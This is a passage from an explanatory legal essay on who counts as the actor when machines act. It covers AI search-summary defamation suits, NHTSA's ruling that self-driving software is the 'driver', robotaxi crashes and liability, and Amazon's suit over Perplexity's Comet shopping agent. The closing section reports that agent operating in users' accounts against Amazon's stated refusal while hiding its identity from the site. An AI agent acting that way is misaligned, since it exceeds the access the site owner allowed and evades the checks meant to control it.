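The suit has made little progress since March 2025 because Google tried to move it to federal court. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that a federal judge found in January 2026 that Google had applied too late, and the case returned to state court. Google had known from the beginning that the case was large enough for federal court, because Wolf River had put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million in a letter sent with the complaint.

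In July a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss a similar suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, over false statements that Google's AI had generated about him. The opinion, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), leaves open whether AI output counts as the company's speech, among other novel questions. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports on the ruling.

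Unlike Walters, Wolf River can point to readers who believed the accusation and to money it lost as a result. It will still have to show that Google was at fault, which is difficult when no employee saw the text and the software composes a new answer for every search. The Munich judges observed that Google could compare an overview with the pages it cites, which suggests a possible measure of reasonable care. If Wolf River's account is accurate, that comparison would have shown that none of the cited pages supported the claim about a lawsuit.

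## Who is the driver when no person is driving?

Google first argued that software could be a driver in November 2015, in a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets safety standards for new vehicles. Google wanted to build a car with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA had written its standards for cars with human drivers, and its regulations defined the driver as the occupant sitting "immediately behind the steering control system", which no occupant of Google's car could do.

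The definition of "driver" mattered because many standards require equipment to be within the driver's reach or view. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior government approval, and NHTSA tests some of them afterward. Google therefore had to work out for itself how a car without a human driver could meet those standards. It didn't want to add controls just to comply, because passengers might use them to override the software and make the car less safe.

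Google offered NHTSA three readings:

- The word "driver" means nothing in a car that no human drives, so the rules that mention a driver don't apply to it.
- The driver is the self-driving system, the computer that steers, brakes and watches the road.
- The "driver's position" is the left front seat, whether or not the person sitting there can control anything.

Google wanted the software to count as the driver where a rule required someone to operate a control. But for most rules that use the driver's seat or eyes as a reference point, such as the one on which part of the windshield the wipers must clear, it wanted the person in the left front seat to count as the driver.

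On February 4, 2016, NHTSA (2016) accepted the second reading and rejected the third for nearly every purpose. Its definition of a driver depended on who controls the steering, and a passenger in the left front seat of Google's car could not steer. If no occupant can drive the vehicle, the agency wrote, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", which in Google's car was a piece of equipment. Six days later, the Los Angeles Times' *Who's the driver of that Google car?* (2016) told readers that a driver didn't have to be human.

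### Warning lights and a brake pedal

The answer helped Google with the standard on controls and displays, which requires certain controls to be within reach of a driver wearing a seat belt, and warning lights to be where the driver can see them. Since the software was the driver, NHTSA agreed that only the software had to be able to operate the controls, so Google could keep them away from passengers. The warning lights likewise had to be "visible" to the software. The agency also said Google might be able to certify that a rear brake light caused no distracting reflections in the software's "eyes".

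NHTSA had accepted Google's argument about what "driver" meant, but Google still could not certify the car. The agency had no test for whether software can detect a warning light, and it concluded that Google could not certify compliance with a rule the agency could not check. It said the same about the rules on mirrors and rearview cameras, where sensor data might replace the view a human driver needs.

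The brake standard was a harder obstacle because it requires that the main brakes "be activated by means of a foot control". NHTSA accepted that the software was the driver for this rule too, and that it might stop the car as quickly as the standard demands. But the foot-control requirement couldn't be met, because the software had no feet and the car had no brake pedal. An agency can clarify a rule by interpretation but can't repeal its plain words that way, so NHTSA would have to propose an amendment and take public comments. It suggested that Google apply for an exemption in the meantime.

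For turn signals, NHTSA agreed that the software was the "operator" that makes them flash, but the standard also required a manual way to cancel them. Calling the software a driver can satisfy a rule about what the driver must know or do, but not a rule that requires a control worked by hand or foot.

NHTSA (2020) withdrew the part of its 2016 letter about testing, which it described as a misreading of the statute. Its example was electronic stability control, which adjusts the brakes to keep a car from skidding. The official test uses a machine that turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern, so nobody can run it on a car without a steering wheel. Under the 2016 letter, the maker of such a car could not certify it without an exemption, but the 2020 notice lets the maker rely on simulations or other tests if it takes reasonable care. The notice did not change the letter's reading of "driver",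 and it confirmed that a car without a brake pedal still failed the brake standard.

In June 2026 the agency proposed to remove that obstacle as well. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* says that vehicles designed never to have a human driver would no longer need hand or foot brakes, but would still have to stop within the same distances. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), explains that testers would measure the distance from when the software sends its electronic command, instead of when a foot presses the pedal. The brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat, since these cars would carry passengers but no driver.

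That last change comes close to the first of Google's readings, in which the car has no driver. It also makes more sense than the 2016 answer for warning lights, because software learns of a brake fault from an electronic signal, whereas the passengers may need to see a light. NHTSA has not stopped describing the automated system as the driver, though. A regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal rules, lists a planned rule on the areas in which an automated driving system "would be the sole driver". NHTSA (2026) took comments on the brake proposal until August 26, and no final rule appears to have followed.

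### What the letter did not decide

The 2016 letter did not make anyone liable for a crash. The U.S. government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, while the states decide who may drive and, for the most part, who pays after an accident. Under federal law, meeting a safety standard doesn't excuse a manufacturer from common-law liability. NHTSA limited its answer to the facts Google had described and reserved the right to change it. IndustryWeek's *Google Car Could Be Its Own Driver* noted that the letter did not change the rules of the road, and quoted Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx, who said manufacturers still had to prove that their vehicles met federal safety standards.

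The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog objected that the technology was not ready. Google's reports on its test cars listed 119 occasions when the system disengaged because the sensors had misperceived something, such as an overhanging branch, and 55 when the car was making an unwanted maneuver. These figures were a good reason to keep a human at the controls in 2016, but the software could drive badly and still be the driver.

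NHTSA can treat unsafe driving by an automated system as a vehicle defect, hold the company that made the system responsible, and oversee a recall. It has no such power over careless human drivers. The same swerve can therefore be both a driving error and a product defect, and the choice between the two matters a great deal in court.

### Laws that name someone

A 2012 California statute defined the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is sitting there, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". The second part resembles the Cablevision ruling, which treated the customer who pressed "record" as the maker of the copy. It works well for an owner who sends an empty car to park itself, but it is less clear for a robotaxi, because the passenger may start the trip by tapping a screen. The better reading is that the company engages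 the technology when it puts the car into service, since a taxi passenger who chooses the destination and tells the driver to go isn't considered the driver either.

Under a law Texas passed in 2017, the owner of an automated driving system counted as the vehicle's operator while the system was engaged, even if the owner was not in the car. This rule applied "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and motor vehicle laws. The statute also deemed the system itself to be licensed to drive. This legal fiction made the owner responsible for traffic violations without deciding whether software can have duties. Because of the word "solely", the rule did not settle who pays an injured person.

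The Texas legislature revised this scheme in 2025. Companies now need state authorization to carry passengers or goods commercially in vehicles with no human driver, and the state can suspend or restrict the authorization of a company whose vehicles endanger the public. The original law relied mainly on naming an operator after something went wrong, while the revision has officials decide beforehand whether a company may operate. Other states are still writing their rules. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that driverless trucks have met public wariness and lawsuits as they move from testing to regular use.

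Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides a human driver's responsibilities between people and companies. If a car can drive itself but has someone in position to take over, that person is the "user-in-charge". They can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, including for speeding or running a red light. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take control when the car properly signals them to. Each approved vehicle also has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. Regulators can fine this company, order changes or withdraw the approval. A car with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator to oversee it. The act also makes it a crime for companies to give regulators false safety information or withhold it. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027.

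The British approach addresses how to treat a person who is in the driver's seat but isn't driving, a problem the American definitions leave open. California's definition makes that person the operator simply for sitting there. Under the British act, the person's status depends on whether the car was driving itself, with approval, at the time.

Under a 2017 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act, a person who activates an automated driving function is still the driver, even without touching the wheel. They may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over. In 2021 Germany also allowed vehicles without a driver in approved areas. Each must have a "technical supervisor", a person who doesn't have to watch constantly but can shut the vehicle down remotely or approve a maneuver it proposes.

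Compensation in Germany depends much less on these definitions. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, has long been liable without proof of fault for injuries caused by its operation, and insurance covers the claim. Someone hit by a driverless car can therefore be paid before anyone decides who was driving. Britain reached a similar position with a 2018 statute under which the insurer pays when a car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. In most American states, the injured person still has to prove that a particular person or company was at fault, or that the vehicle was defective.

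### Parking tickets and illegal turns

A parking officer rarely sees who left a car at the curb, so parking law makes the registered owner responsible for the fine, whether a person or a computer parked the car. *The Washington Post* reported that Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, with fines totaling $65,065.

Police write the ticket for a moving violation, such as running a red light, to the person at the wheel, who may have to appear in court and can lose their license after enough violations. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They had nobody to cite, and the department remarked online that its citation books had no box for "robot".

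California could have solved this by applying its definition of "operator" to traffic tickets, as Texas did, but it created a separate notice instead. Since July 1, 2026, under a law passed in 2024, a police officer who sees a driverless vehicle break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The notice is not a fine, and it goes to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits that driverless cars need. The same law requires companies to let emergency officials order their cars out of an area.

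A fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a company with thousands of cars, but losing a permit can end its business in the state. A notice without a fine is therefore not necessarily special treatment, even though a person who made the same U-turn would have to pay. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service the next year. How much the new notices matter will depend on how far officials act on them, and the statute gives officials a lot of discretion.

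### A sentence in brackets

In January 2026, Congress considered naming the software as the driver. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, released a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill to regulate automated vehicles nationally. Versions of it had failed since 2017. The bill would require manufacturers to prepare a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. According to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), state and local governments could not ban the sale of vehicles from a company that did so, though states might still be able to regulate cars already in use.

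The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that can perform the whole task of driving, whether everywhere or only in set conditions. A bracketed sentence after the definition provides that the system "shall be considered to be the driver of a vehicle" when it is engaged. Drafters normally use brackets for wording they have not settled.

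The sentence would have had less legal effect than it seems to, because the draft's definitions applied only to a few listed sections of federal vehicle safety law, not to state traffic codes or injury claims. A company could still have cited it in other disputes to argue that Congress had recognized the machine as the driver. The sentence also covered systems that drive only until they ask a human to take over, so a person in what the same draft calls "the driver's seat" could have been obliged to respond to that request without being the car's driver.

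The next version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), dated February 8, dropped the sentence. It keeps essentially the same definition of the system but doesn't name a driver. It still requires manufacturers to explain how their systems can obey state and local traffic laws, so in practice the system would have a driver's duties without being called the driver.

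Two days later a House panel advanced the bill 12 to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, and that opponents worried about limits on state power and weak reporting of safety data. By mid-June the House Energy and Commerce Committee still had no bipartisan agreement, though its leaders hoped to add the bill to a larger transportation package (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*).

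That package contained separate rules for driverless trucks and buses, which another House committee had approved 62 to 2 in May. Anyone who drives such a vehicle remotely, or stands ready to take over, would need the proper license, and time spent monitoring it would count as driving time under the rules that limit truckers' hours. Fatigue impairs monitoring as well as driving. But the package was in trouble by the autumn. On November 18, Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that campaigners were pressing House Democrats to abandon it.

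### Can a car drive negligently?

Oscar Nilsson was riding his motorcycle in San Francisco on December 7, 2017, when he collided with a Chevrolet Bolt that Cruise was testing. A Cruise employee was in the driver's seat as a backup. According to Nilsson, the Bolt began to change lanes, he moved ahead in the lane it was leaving, and it then swerved back and knocked him to the ground. Cruise told the state that Nilsson had just passed between two lanes of cars and had steered into the side of the Bolt, and that the police had found him at fault.

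Someone hurt by a machine would normally bring a product liability claim. For a self-driving car, that would require experts to examine the software and sensor records and explain why the car turned when it did. In *Nilsson v. General Motors*, filed in January 2018, Nilsson instead made a single claim of negligence, alleging that the vehicle itself "drove in such a negligent manner" that it veered into the next lane.

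This wording helps the injured person because a jury can decide whether a swerve was careless by comparing it with what a reasonable driver would have done, without learning how the software works. GM would then be liable for the car roughly as an employer is liable for an employee under *respondeat superior*. But negligence law applies to people and companies, and nobody has established that a car, unlike an employee, can owe another motorist a duty of care.

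In its answer, GM admitted that the Bolt had to use reasonable care in driving but denied that it had failed to do so. GM did not claim that the car had acted on its own, a defense that California has since barred for AI systems. The parties settled later in 2018, so no court ruled on whether the complaint was proper.

A court could accept Nilsson's idea without saying that the car itself drove negligently. The claim would be that GM drove negligently through a computer, much as a newspaper publishes through its presses. The standard would still be that of a careful driver, but the company would owe the duty. This version seems better because it spares the plaintiff an expensive argument about software and keeps the company from blaming the car.

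### The person in the seat

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 40 miles per hour, with Uber's safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents, found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each change restarted its prediction of her path. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. To prevent unnecessary braking, Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, and it had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's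 system was driving. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor management of safety risks and of its operators among the contributing factors.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within days of the crash. In 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offense, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

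The prosecution could rely on the ordinary idea of a driver, because Vasquez was sitting in the driver's seat, could have braked, and was there to do so. An attentive person would probably have avoided the crash. Still, it is uncomfortable that the only person convicted was the one with the least influence over how the car behaved. Uber had chosen the delay, switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and left one person alone in a car that had to be watched for hours but almost never needed help. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

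Criminal law makes this outcome more likely because prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind, which is easier to do for a woman who was watching a show than for engineers who each made one decision. A civil jury can instead divide responsibility among them.

### When the human is still the driver

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise, so it falls outside the definition of an automated driving system in NHTSA's rules and the SELF DRIVE Act. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The Tesla ran through a T-intersection at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend,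 Dillon Angulo.

McGee settled with the victims. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, tried in federal court in Miami, Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash because he was the driver, had pressed the accelerator and had taken his eyes off the road. The plaintiffs did not need to dispute those facts to claim that Tesla had designed Autopilot defectively and failed to warn people properly. They said Tesla let drivers use the system on roads it was not meant for, did too little to check that they were paying attention, and promoted it as more capable than it was.

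On August 1, 2025, the jury held McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom found that the evidence supported the verdict and refused to overturn it or order a new trial.

Tesla lost although no one found that its software was the driver, much as Snap could be sued as the designer of its Speed Filter although a teenager was at the wheel. The verdict therefore gives little guidance about a robotaxi crash. A robotaxi passenger has no pedal to press and no duty to watch the road, so the company that runs the car cannot shift two-thirds of the fault to a driver like George McGee. But the injured person would lose the kind of evidence that hurt Tesla most, which showed how it had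 encouraged a driver to trust the machine too much. They would have to prove a defect in the software, or persuade a court to consider the simpler question raised in Nilsson, whether a careful driver would have done the same thing.

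## Which view won each fight, and why?

Neither view won everywhere, and for most of these technologies the answer changed over time or differed between countries.

| Technology | Who wanted the conduit label | Who the law treated as the actor | Who decided | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopiers | Libraries, and copy shops that said they stood in for their customers | The reader at a self-service machine; the library or shop when its staff made the copies | Courts in the United States, Australia and Canada; Congress for self-service machines in American libraries | Remote services compared themselves to self-service copiers. Cablevision won in 2008 and Aereo lost in 2014. |
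| VCRs | Sony | The viewer, whose time-shifting was fair use | U.S. Supreme Court, 5–4, in 1984 | Congress put a levy on digital audio recorders in 1992. In 2005 the Court denied protection to sellers who encourage infringement. |
| File-sharing | Napster, Aimster and Grokster | The users, though the companies lost for their part in the copying | Federal courts, including the Supreme Court in 2005 | In 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Cox* that knowing about infringement is not enough for contributory liability. |
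| Websites | Online services such as Prodigy | The person who wrote the post | Congress, in Section 230 (1996) | Plaintiffs began suing over product design, and juries found against Meta and Google in 2026. |
| Search engines | Google, for links, snippets, suggestions and summaries, but not for rankings | The author of the linked page; in Germany, Google for its search suggestions | Courts in several countries; in the United States, mostly under Section 230 | In 2026 a Munich court treated AI Overviews as Google's own content. Google said it would appeal. |
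| Self-driving cars | Nobody in the usual sense. Google wanted its software to count as the driver. | The software under federal equipment rules; the system's owner under Texas traffic law | NHTSA and legislatures | In 2026 the drafters of a House bill dropped a sentence that made the software the driver. |

Six technologies are too few to prove a general explanation, especially when there are more explanations than technologies. Most of the decisions are American, and they are famous partly because appeals judges wrote long opinions. Uber and General Motors settled the civil claims over their test cars, so no court ruled on whether either company had been driving. Several of the results depended on one or two votes. If one more justice had sided with the studios in 1984, the VCR makers would have lost, and scholars would have to explain the opposite result.

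Courts and regulators were also applying different bodies of law. A copyright owner complains about a copy, a defamed person about a communication, and NHTSA was interpreting rules about wipers and brake pedals. The technology alone can't explain the outcomes, because courts disagreed even about the same kind of machine. The high courts of Australia and Canada reached opposite conclusions about self-service copiers in libraries, and courts in Munich and Berlin did the same about AI search answers within a week of each other.

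### A continuing link to users

Sony won its case, having had no contact with its customers after the sale, while Napster lost because its servers took part in every search. A company with an ongoing connection to its users has the chance to see infringement and stop it, so a court can blame it for doing neither.

Cox and Grokster do not fit this pattern. Cox knew about infringement on its network and could cut subscribers off, yet all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for it. Grokster had designed its software to work without contact, and the Court still ruled against it. The Court observed that Cox could not tell which user of a shared connection had copied a song, but under Justice Thomas's rule a provider that could tell would also win. The link still matters for vicarious liability.

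Chiang values the link as a way to collect royalties. For this to work, a company must be able to block users and must normally do business with them already. Payment can be indirect, so Grokster qualified because it sold advertising, while a noncommercial site such as Wikipedia generally would not. A company should never be liable if that would harm lawful users. If phone makers had to pay for pirated music files, they might disable all music files or raise prices for everyone.

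This theory fits *Cox* well, although Chiang published it four years earlier. Chiang lists Verizon, another internet provider, among the companies that could obstruct file-sharing, then explains how broad liability would harm lawful customers. The theory also fits the Betamax case. It fits Napster less well, because the Ninth Circuit accepted that the service had lawful uses but still ruled against it, partly on a broad version of vicarious liability that Chiang argues against. The theory covers only patents and copyright. It doesn't explain Lunney or Zeran, because libel involves no royalties.

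Most explanations based on how closely a company is connected to the infringement fail to account for two Ninth Circuit rulings. A seller of online pornography sued Google for linking to pirate websites, and Visa and Mastercard for processing payments to the same sites. The court held that Google could be secondarily liable but that the card companies could not, although they charged those sites higher fees. Chiang finds no clear reason for the difference.

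### The company's own words

In the search cases, a company's responsibility mostly grew with how much of the text its software wrote. A court held that Google did not publish the article about Defteros by linking to it, but German courts held Google responsible for search suggestions and later for whole summaries. Roommates.com fits this pattern, since it lost its protection from liability for questions it had written itself.

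Search also has two exceptions. Google's software created the apparent accusation against O'Kroley by cutting text out of the middle of an excerpt, but he still lost under Section 230. When Search King complained about its ranking, Google won because the ranking was Google's own opinion, which made Google an actor but also gave it a constitutional defense.

The explanation fails for cars, because driving involves no words. A broader version, in which the outcome depends on who supplied the part that made the event unlawful, works better. Sony supplied the recorder but not the programs. A robotaxi passenger chooses the destination, and the company does all the driving. Aereo is the exception, because it lost even though the broadcasters supplied the programs and the subscribers picked them.

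### Proof of purpose

Grokster and StreamCast lost because their advertisements and internal messages showed that they aimed to promote infringement. Cox, which had warned and suspended customers, won. The companies' purpose explains these two results better than anything else, but the explanation is partly circular because the Court wrote the rule that made purpose decisive in *Cox* itself.

Purpose does not explain cases where the company itself did the act. James Smith of Michigan Document Services thought his coursepacks were lawful, and nobody at Google meant to call a German publisher a fraud. Chiang points out that American copyright and patent law holds direct infringers liable whatever they intended. Purpose therefore matters only after a court has decided that somebody else was the actor.

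A bad purpose is not always enough to make a company liable, either. Limelight Networks delivered web content by a patented method that, slightly simplified, had two steps. Limelight carried out one step and had its customers carry out the other, so nobody performed both. Chiang calls Limelight a "paradigmatic bad actor", but in 2014 the Supreme Court reversed a ruling against it because a company can't be liable for inducing infringement that no one has directly committed. Splitting an act between a company and its customer can therefore leave no one who legally counts as the actor, at least for a while.

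### Someone else to sue

Whether plaintiffs could sue someone else does not consistently explain who won. Anderson could sue the preacher who recorded the accusations, and Defteros could sue *The Age*, but both lost against the intermediary. The Munich publishers could sue only Google, because the linked pages were accurate, and they won. But O'Brien, Lunney and Zeran never identified the person responsible, and they also lost. In *Cox*, Thomas acknowledged that suing individual file-sharers achieves little but still ruled against the record labels.

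Chiang argues that this reasoning, as a general theory, has no stopping point, because letting a copyright owner sue more people nearly always makes the copyright more effective. Judges therefore need some other reason to hold the company responsible. The Munich judges had one, because Google's software had produced the false claims. The remedy may also have made the decision easier, since an order to stop repeating a claim costs a company much less than damages for what a stranger wrote.

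### Popular habits and new inventions

Judge Davis noticed that scholars had always copied articles and that almost nobody thought it wrong. By the time the Supreme Court ruled on the Betamax, people ordinarily used it to tape programs and watch them later. Judges may well hesitate to rule that something millions of people do at home is illegal.

But file-sharing was popular too, and its popularity counted against it because more users meant more harm. Popularity seems to help a technology when the popular use is private, as home taping was, and the copyright owner can't show a loss.

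Judges have also worried about suppressing inventions. *Nice Questions Unanswered* quotes the Ninth Circuit's remark that every new way of reproducing sound since the player piano had "struck a dissonant chord" with music copyright owners. Stevens feared that the studios would gain control over recorders as well as films. It is hard to know how much the resulting rule helped inventors. Reese, who thinks the rule has worked fairly well, cites a software industry group's claim that companies invested billions of dollars relying on it. He also cites the law professor Jessica Litman, who doubts that it protected innovators much.

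The fear of stifling new technology did not save Aimster or Aereo, though both were new, but it did limit the ruling against Aereo. Justice Breyer declined to decide anything about cloud storage, so the Court could stop Aereo without threatening other businesses.

### Laws that an industry asked for

Legislatures ended some of these fights more firmly than courts did. Internet providers lobbied for Section 230 because they wanted the protection that telephone companies had as conduits, according to an article on the word "platform" by Gillespie, a communication scholar. Legislatures gave libraries an exemption for self-service copiers and gave cable companies compulsory licenses.

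Being well organized is not enough to win. The film studios were well organized, but in 1982 they could not persuade Congress to impose a royalty on VCRs, because the manufacturers were organized too. Automakers and technology companies have wanted a national law on self-driving cars since 2017 and still don't have one.

Bargaining power explains the outcome best where one side had no lobby. Copyright owners had trade associations in the 1990s, and Congress left copyright out of Section 230, then gave owners a procedure for having copies taken down. People defamed by strangers, such as Zeran, had no trade association and got no such procedure. Congress had other motives, including encouraging moderation, but the difference in bargaining power probably contributed.

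### Did a clever machine ever decide a case?

No court in these fights excused a company, or held it liable, because its machine was sophisticated. Several companies benefited from machines that were merely automatic, because no employee acted between the customer's choice and the result. The equipment that played Jackson's recordings was simple, and so in principle was Cablevision's recorder, which responded to the press of a button.

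NHTSA's 2016 letter comes closest to an exception, because Google's software counted as the driver only if it performed the whole task of driving. But the definition the agency applied did not depend on skill.

Judges' ideas about machines help to explain this. Calo (2017), in *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, searched the summaries that precede American court opinions for the word "robot" and set aside the cases about real robots. In the rest, judges nearly always used the word for a person without any discretion. One example is *Frye v. Baskin*, a 1950 Missouri case. A boy named John let his date, Kathryn, drive his father's Jeep, although she did not know how. He called out a direction and then reversed it, and she crashed while trying to obey. The father sued her, and the jury found in her favor. The appeals court upheld the verdict, reasoning that John was really the driver and that she had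 controlled the car "as if she had been a robot or an automaton".

Kathryn was a conduit, even though she sat in the driver's seat and held the wheel. Sixty-six years later, NHTSA treated a self-driving system as the driver of a car in which nobody would hold a wheel. Both decisions depended on who or what was in control.

Calo thinks judges' picture of a robot is out of date, because machines increasingly act in ways their makers did not foresee. *Robots in American Law* (Calo, 2016), a study of half a century of cases, had already found that mistaken ideas about robots led judges to questionable or contradictory results. Richards and Smart (2016), in *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, warn of the opposite error, the idea that robots are just like people, which they call the "Android Fallacy". *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that injury law expects either a simple tool that a person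 controls or an independent person with legal duties of their own. AI systems fit neither description, because they act with some independence but are still property.

Chiang offers a simpler approach to capable machines. If a bookstore sells a pirated book, the store is the seller whether a cashier or a robot completes the sale. This approach works whenever the machine is plainly doing the company's business, but it is less helpful when a customer has told the machine what to do.

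The sophistication of the software has affected these rulings indirectly, because the more the software does, the less anyone else contributes. Google's software wrote whole sentences about the Munich publisher, so the court could not attribute them to the linked pages. If a cruder program had copied a sentence from one of those pages, the court could have attributed it to the page's author.

### Does the label follow the result?

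A skeptic would say that judges first decide who should pay and then call the company a conduit or an actor to match. The rulings that Western Union published a libel and the telephone company did not are good evidence for this. In *Aereo*, the two sides agreed about the equipment but not about how to describe it.

Calo cites an idea from the law professor Orin Kerr that applies well to that dispute. Kerr observed that people can describe the internet as a user sees it, as a virtual place, or as an engineer sees it, as computers joined by wires, and that the choice can decide a case. Breyer took the viewer's perspective and saw a cable company, while Scalia took the engineer's and saw equipment that sat idle until a subscriber used it. Both had the facts right, so something else had to settle which description to use.

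Menell and Nimmer argue in *Legal Realism in Action* (2007) that courts kept applying ordinary injury law to copyright cases after the Betamax ruling, and that the ruling suffered a "de facto demise". Nineteen years later, *Cox* put the Betamax test back at the center of contributory liability, so the ruling had more lasting influence than they thought.

Some cases contradict the skeptic. The judge in the Drudge case would have preferred to hold AOL liable, but Section 230 forbade it. Roommates.com lost its Section 230 protection but still won. Google persuaded NHTSA that its software was the driver but still could not certify the car. In all three, the words of a statute or regulation limited what the decision-maker could do. The skeptic is more persuasive about terms that judges define for themselves, such as "publish" or "authorize", because the policy reasons are hard to separate from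 the definition.

Companies choose labels for themselves without waiting for a court. *The politics of ‘platforms’* (Gillespie, 2010) traces how YouTube came to call itself a "platform". YouTube used the word to suggest a place to speak when addressing users and a place to sell when addressing advertisers. In policy debates, the word suggested a neutral surface with no responsibility for what people do on it, much as "conduit" does. Viacom, which was suing YouTube over copyright, instead called it a "distributor". Gillespie objects that "platform" conceals the company's choices, such as its 2008 decision to push sexually suggestive videos down its "Most Viewed" pages. Sixteen years later, in *Moody*, the platforms themselves claimed such choices as their own speech.

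The U.S. Justice Department argued that an email was like a postcard, which anyone who handles it can read, rather than a sealed letter. According to Calo, some courts accepted this argument and gave email less protection from searches.

A 2011 experiment tested how much such comparisons sway people. Psychologists asked 485 people how to deal with crime in an imaginary city. Of those who read that crime was a "virus", 56 percent recommended more enforcement, compared with 74 percent of those who read that it was a "wild beast". Calo treats the result as evidence of how strongly a single word can change people's approach. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by Matthijs Maas, is more cautious because most people favored enforcement under either description.

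Maas collects 55 comparisons for AI, from "tool" and "agent" to "animal" and "brain", and argues that none is simply wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. In lawsuits over AI image generators, the plaintiffs called the models "collage tools" that store compressed copies of pictures. Critics replied that the models store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes measurements. Whether a model contains copies is partly a question of fact, so a comparison can be wrong about it and mislead a judge.

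In different disputes, Google has wanted to be treated as a neutral pointer, a speaker and the maker of a "driver". This is not necessarily hypocritical, since each label applied to a different legal question. Other industries also shift positions. Gillespie notes that Hollywood studios ask Congress for stronger copyright laws at one hearing and for less government involvement in film ratings at the next.

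The word "agent" is open to the same treatment. Desai and Riedl complain that legal scholars apply a "duck test" to AI, treating software as a legal agent because it looks and behaves like one. The label now has commercial consequences, as in Amazon's suit against Perplexity over an AI agent that shops for its users.

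## Is an AI agent its user's tool or its maker's act?

Perplexity, an AI start-up, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Like Google Chrome, it runs on the user's own computer, and its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon.com when the user asks. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow the agent to shop there, and told the company again afterward. Perplexity carried on, and Amazon sued.

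According to the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, which the Assistant carries out in the browser. On the evidence before the court, only the browser communicated with Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

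Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site, according to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley. Comet worked inside customers' password-protected accounts, which hold their addresses, payment details and orders. It also did not identify the agent in its user-agent string, the text a browser sends to a website to identify the visiting software. Amazon could have used that information to block the Assistant. Amazon complained that it could not tell the agent's activity from a human customer's.

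Amazon was also a competitor, since it had launched AI agents of its own in 2025.

### Two permissions

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. The federal act lets a company sue anyone who intentionally accesses its computers without authorization and obtains information, if the company loses at least $5,000 in a year as a result. Amazon argued that Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers through the Assistant. The customers had agreed to this, but Amazon had not.

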